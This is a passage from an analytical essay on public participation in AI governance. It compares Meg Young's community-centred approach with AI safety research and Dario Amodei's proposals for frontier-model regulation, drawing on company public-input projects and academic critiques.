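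On this reading, part of the ceiling can be raised. A law or a different owner could change a developer's incentives, and developers could offer several sets of defaults instead of one. Communities can also join forces. In a journalism case that Suresh and colleagues describe, writers and publishers act through a union to demand payment for their work or its removal from training data. This could give them control over some of the data, though not over the model. No single community can own a choice that the model must make in the same way for everyone, but that remaining limit is narrower than the word "intractable" suggests.

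Money will not resolve the third tension, though. A company that values public input for improving its product will pay for input that does that, but it has no reason to pay for a process that might end in a refusal.

### What AI companies let the public decide

The public-input projects of 2025 and 2026 support this. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected and explained the rankings, but did not review the Spec itself.

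OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, a researcher or a model drafted changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some of these, deferred others and set the rest aside.

OpenAI had a fair reason not to adopt everything. Participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time, so they had little reason to consider whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate people on a large scale. But OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants, which would have been a modest step toward letting them correct the company.

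OpenAI's general procedure is similar. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes, but only employees can propose edits directly, and the company gives final approval.

Outsiders had a smaller part in Anthropic's current constitution than in its 2023 experiment, where they voted on the rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges external reviewers' feedback on a draft and lists several Claude models among its authors.

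Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum in November 2025 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the forum as "putting everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says more modestly that 503 people in India and the United States provided "considered feedback". One of the forum's two guiding questions was where users see the most value in agents, which is a market research question.

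These companies let people influence a design when the company agreed with them, but kept the other three powers for themselves. Daly notes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026) that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. Austin argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. OpenAI's survey did best on transparency, since the company published its data and listed its method's weaknesses. It did worst on accountability, because participants whose views OpenAI set aside had nobody to appeal to.

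### Whether participation is worth its cost

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that people should have this kind of power over AI design. In his 2022 paper *Against "Democratizing AI"*, which Maas and Moreno Inglés summarize, he points out that participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. He thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting when an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or binds them into a system of cooperation. He argues that AI does none of this by itself. It coerces only where the state was already coercive, as in the courts, and its deep effects come from the society around it. He favors public deliberation about how to govern AI, but thinks the arguments for public participation in its design are weak.

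Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and justice now depend on it and nobody can opt out. This stretches the meaning of "coerce" a long way. Nobody can easily opt out of the electricity grid either, but most people would rather have it well regulated than help design it. Their stronger reply is that designers build choices into a system, such as what counts as fair, so its effects cannot all be blamed on society.

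Himmelreich's exception also covers most of the cases Young cares about, since police cameras, risk scores in court and benefits software all serve institutions that already coerce people. He could answer that elected bodies govern those institutions and that we should improve them instead of adding workshops. That answer is weakest for people who can't vote, including children and many immigrants, who are often the people such systems affect most. It is much stronger for a chatbot that people can choose not to use.

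Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that much of the debate is superficial. They compare a developer who invites participation with a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well today but can stop tomorrow. They argue that participation needs legal "teeth", and the European Union's AI Act has few. Under the Act, providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and organizations using high-risk systems "could" do so.

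They propose that the law require every design process to include an independent person trained in choosing and involving stakeholders. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and what they did about it. Participants could contest the result, and someone independent would check it. They also suggest exploring cooperative ownership, which looks more feasible for a subfloor than for a foundation model because foundation models cost so much to build.

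These rules would make it harder to ignore people quietly. But Maas and Moreno Inglés say that real control would require being able to refuse a system, and their legal proposals don't include a veto. Without one, a developer could record every objection, explain why it disagreed, and release the system anyway. The participation ledger proposed in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) has the same problem. By linking each person's contribution to changes in the system, it would give people evidence for a complaint, but they would still need someone with the authority to act on it.

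That authority already exists for systems that governments buy. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should involve people in commissioning and procurement, not only ask for feedback after a system is running. Before a city signs a contract, it can decline the deal or write residents' conditions into the terms. A clause that ends the contract if the vendor fails an independent test would give residents a remedy that a court could enforce, provided the city was willing to use it.

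## Where her approach meets and parts from AI safety

Young appears to have published no direct statement on AI safety, meaning research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from AI, including misuse and loss of human control. She also appears to have published no direct statement on the risk of human extinction from AI or on rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time). Her Data & Society profile describes work on how government, workplaces and schools adopt AI, and mentions none of these subjects. Her colleagues have said much more about them, and their opinions are easily mistaken for hers.

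Speaking for herself in Data & Society's announcement of AI Civics, Young said that many people felt "forced into a reactive position" because schools and workplaces were adopting AI rapidly without consulting students, families or workers.

Metcalf and Young (2025), in *Tech Power and the Crisis of Democracy*, come a little closer to the subject. They argue that a few technology billionaires were using AI to concentrate power in the second Trump administration, and that the software could serve this purpose without working. They mention safety only when they complain that federal agencies gave AI tools to their entire staffs with little sign of care for safety, security or privacy. They also attack "the myth of AI's limitless potential", the belief that AI can work anywhere without making mistakes. This criticism has little bearing on extreme risks, because a model that mishandles benefit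 claims could still help someone attack a power grid.

The essay opened a series they commissioned. Two other entries criticize talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any task. Young reposted one of them on Bluesky, Natalia Luka's argument that speculation about AGI undermines protections for workers. But people publish and share arguments they only partly agree with, so this is at best a hint of Young's own view.

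Young comes closest to a position on AI safety in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), written with Krafft and other colleagues. They found that AI researchers preferred to define AI by what it does technically, while policymakers compared it with human thinking. Because comparisons with human thinking suit imagined future machines better than license plate readers, they warned that regulators might worry too much about future technologies and too little about existing ones. They did not dismiss the possibility of an existential threat, and one of their surveys asked 98 researchers whether it was relevant to AI development. Their warning was reasonable in 2019, but much of the technology that seemed hypothetical then is now sold commercially. Even a law that covered only existing systems would now have to deal with some of the dangers that safety researchers study.

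### What her colleagues have said

Janet Haven, Data & Society's executive director, addressed a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she accepted that such a scenario was a risk but wanted Congress to start with the harm AI was already doing. She called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable", and contrasted them with nuclear weapons, whose effects the world had seen. She also argued that future dangers would require testing, reporting and the option of refusing a system, all of which laws against present harms would create.

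Her complaint about evidence was too broad even then. Researchers can test whether a model helps people make poisons, and Haven praised some who had. She also classed a machine that attacks critical infrastructure as a thought experiment. Three years later, the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy says legislators worry that AI can break into banks and governments (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Haven's argument about institutions has held up better. The legal power to demand records and stop a system would be useful both for auditing license plate readers and for testing for biological weapons, though learning to do the first would not teach a city to do the second.

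In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian J. Chen, the institute's policy director, objects to the term because he fears it will reduce the available remedies to standards, audits and reports. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans safety from mob violence but ended up modernizing the police bureaucracy. Chen agrees that AI should be safe, but thinks campaigners who unite around the term may lose the chance to ask whether anyone should be collecting the data at all. Young and her co-authors had a similar worry about the phrase "algorithmic bias", but she does not seem to have applied it to AI safety.

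### What the two research fields share

Researchers often call work on present harms AI ethics to distinguish it from AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, all collected by July 2025. The ethics set contains every paper from two conferences since 2018, so it includes Young's paper on definitions. The safety papers came from an earlier review, 35 labs and other organizations, and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to compare the vocabulary of the two sets, and then one of them sorted every paper by the risks it addressed and the remedies it proposed.

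Ethics papers were mostly about discrimination and exclusion, while safety papers dealt more with badly specified systems and models that fail in unfamiliar conditions. But seven kinds of risk appeared in both fields, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, weak governance and malicious use. At least five kinds of remedy did too. Ethics researchers, however, often worked with the people a system affects, an approach "almost completely absent" from safety research.

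Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields work together on "bridging problems", problems they already share, without first settling their disagreements about values. Testing is a good candidate. A vendor can test a license plate reader on clean plates in good light, and a chatbot may have seen the exam questions during training. Both systems will then score too well, and the solution in both cases is a test that the developer has not seen.

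The study probably understates the overlap, because it left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research. It also relied on titles and abstracts, which show what a paper is about but not whether two fields would agree on what to do. It leaves open whether today's bias and a future loss of control could both be treated as cases of unequal power and lost human agency. Young's work suggests starting with concentrated power, since her essay with Metcalf is about AI concentrating power inside a government and the safety papers include research on AI-assisted coups.

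### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made the most prominent recent case for governing AI through experts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier AI companies. Stanton gives the details:

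1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public".
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
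4. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes itself more capable without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei still opposes a pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

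### Which harms count

This law would hardly apply to a city's license plate readers, since nobody expects them to design a virus or escape human control. Young's approach would start with the drivers the readers harm, whether through errors or accurate matches. It would also consider who else might get the records. Metcalf and Young warn that AI has made activists and immigrants easier to identify and target, and Seattle's mayor paused most of the city's camera expansion over a similar fear.

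Young's side has less to say about the worst dangers of frontier models. Amodei's mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Data & Society asks instead how AI affects people's work and whether data centers raise their neighbors' utility bills. Their concerns are closest on jobs, because Amodei named "serious economic disruption" among the risks in September. But he left it off his list for mandatory testing, so a model could pass every test and still put thousands of people out of work.

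### Who evaluates

Both sides distrust companies that evaluate themselves, but for different reasons. Amodei worries that a single company could endanger the public even if all the others behave well. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) worry instead about companies that cooperate.

Their main example is Pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants. It let researchers at Northeastern University examine its source code for what they called a "cooperative audit". But Pymetrics helped fund the research, the researchers agreed to check only criteria it had given them, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, including its chief executive. Young and her co-authors compare such arrangements with drug trials, where company-sponsored studies tend to favor the sponsor even when the methods are sound.

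But the researchers could hardly have seen the code without the company's permission. Amodei's proposal would help, because evaluators with a legal right of access would not have to bargain for it. By the standard of the Pymetrics case, they would also need independent funding and the freedom to choose their own questions.

Amodei's licensed testers and embedded evaluators would not have to come from an affected community, whereas Young and colleagues wanted their conference to make room for advocates and activists who could speak about harm directly. For license plate readers, drivers and civil rights groups would work with a technical adviser. Few activists could test a frontier model's knowledge of virology, but they could still ask who paid for the test and what result would stop the release, much as residents are meant to question a vendor under the Seattle toolkit.

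### What counts as evidence

Safety research relies heavily on scores that a computer can calculate. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, found such scores in 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the ethics papers. The fields differ more in how often they use evidence from participants, audits or deployed systems. Safety researchers use it at a small fraction of the rate that ethics researchers do.

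An automated score can show how often a license plate reader confuses two plates, but finding out whether officers check a match before they stop the car requires police records and drivers' accounts.

Those accounts have no equivalent when a laboratory tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody has lived through the harm the test is meant to prevent. The safety researchers' methods are clearly better for this kind of test. But even a good score measures only what the model can do, and people outside the laboratory may know more about whether a hospital or water company could cope with an attack.

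### What remedies are open

In principle, a city can keep its police from misusing a license plate reader by refusing to buy one. Refusing a frontier model protects the city much less, because someone elsewhere can still use the model to plan an attack on the city. Haven called the option not to use AI an "irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about existential threats, but to address those threats, the refusal has to come from someone who can prevent the model from being built or released.

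Amodei would give the government that power. It goes well beyond the audits and reports that Chen feared, but officials would use it on one model at a time, and only if the risk were unacceptable. A community in Young's tradition could refuse a system because its members did not want it, even if the system worked perfectly.

Amodei and Young also both complain about speed, Young about how fast schools and employers adopt AI and Amodei about how fast it becomes more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. A few months would be long enough to hold a public forum like Meta's, but the wait is meant to hold back AI that improves AI, not to consult anyone.

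### Dangers without a local public

Safety researchers have a strong objection to starting with the affected community. The worst dangers may not have one, since nobody can say beforehand who would catch an engineered virus. The tests may have to be secret, because publishing what a model knows about making viruses would help people trying to make them. There may also be no time to deliberate. The compromise on kidney allocation took a decade, and AI companies release new models far more often than once a decade. A model could also become dangerous inside the company, before any city or school is offered a contract it could refuse.

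Suresh, Young and their colleagues conceded part of this when they proposed the idea of a participatory ceiling. They suggested getting around it by giving communities more power over local uses. But if the underlying model can help design a weapon, no rule that patients write for their clinic will remove that ability.

The strongest reply for Young's side is that experts can judge how likely a harm is, but not who should bear it or whether the system should exist. Young has not made this argument, though it fits her view that affected people should be able to challenge a system's premise. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, another research organization, made a related point about company leaders in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), saying people no longer look to them to answer "fundamentally social and political questions".

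Suppose testers agree that releasing a model adds a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people, which is ten deaths on average. If the model would also speed up a drug that saves a hundred people, releasing it would save more lives on average than it would take. But the people who would die in the pandemic are mostly not the people the drug would save, and a virologist has no special authority to decide whether that exchange is fair. Whoever applies Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk" has to make this judgment themselves.

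The reply may even overstate the experts' authority. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. When experts disagree this much, their authority on likelihood is weaker too. The debate reached the general public in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. In Dewey's terms, a public is beginning to notice the problem, but its members are spread across the world and have no shared forum like a council meeting.

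Still, the reply does not rule out Amodei's plan. It shows that someone other than the testers should decide how much risk is acceptable. An elected legislature could do that, and Amodei is asking for legislation.

To defend her order of priority, Young would have to add that disasters hurt some people more than others. A cyberattack on hospitals would be worst for patients on ventilators, and a pandemic for people who cannot get a doctor. These groups can be identified in advance and could help set the limits at which a release must stop. Specialists could then test each model against those limits quickly and in secret. This would answer much of the objection about time and secrecy, provided somebody had foreseen the danger. It would not help with a loss of control that could kill everyone, because that would affect every group equally, and Young's rule could not be used to decide whom to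 ask first.
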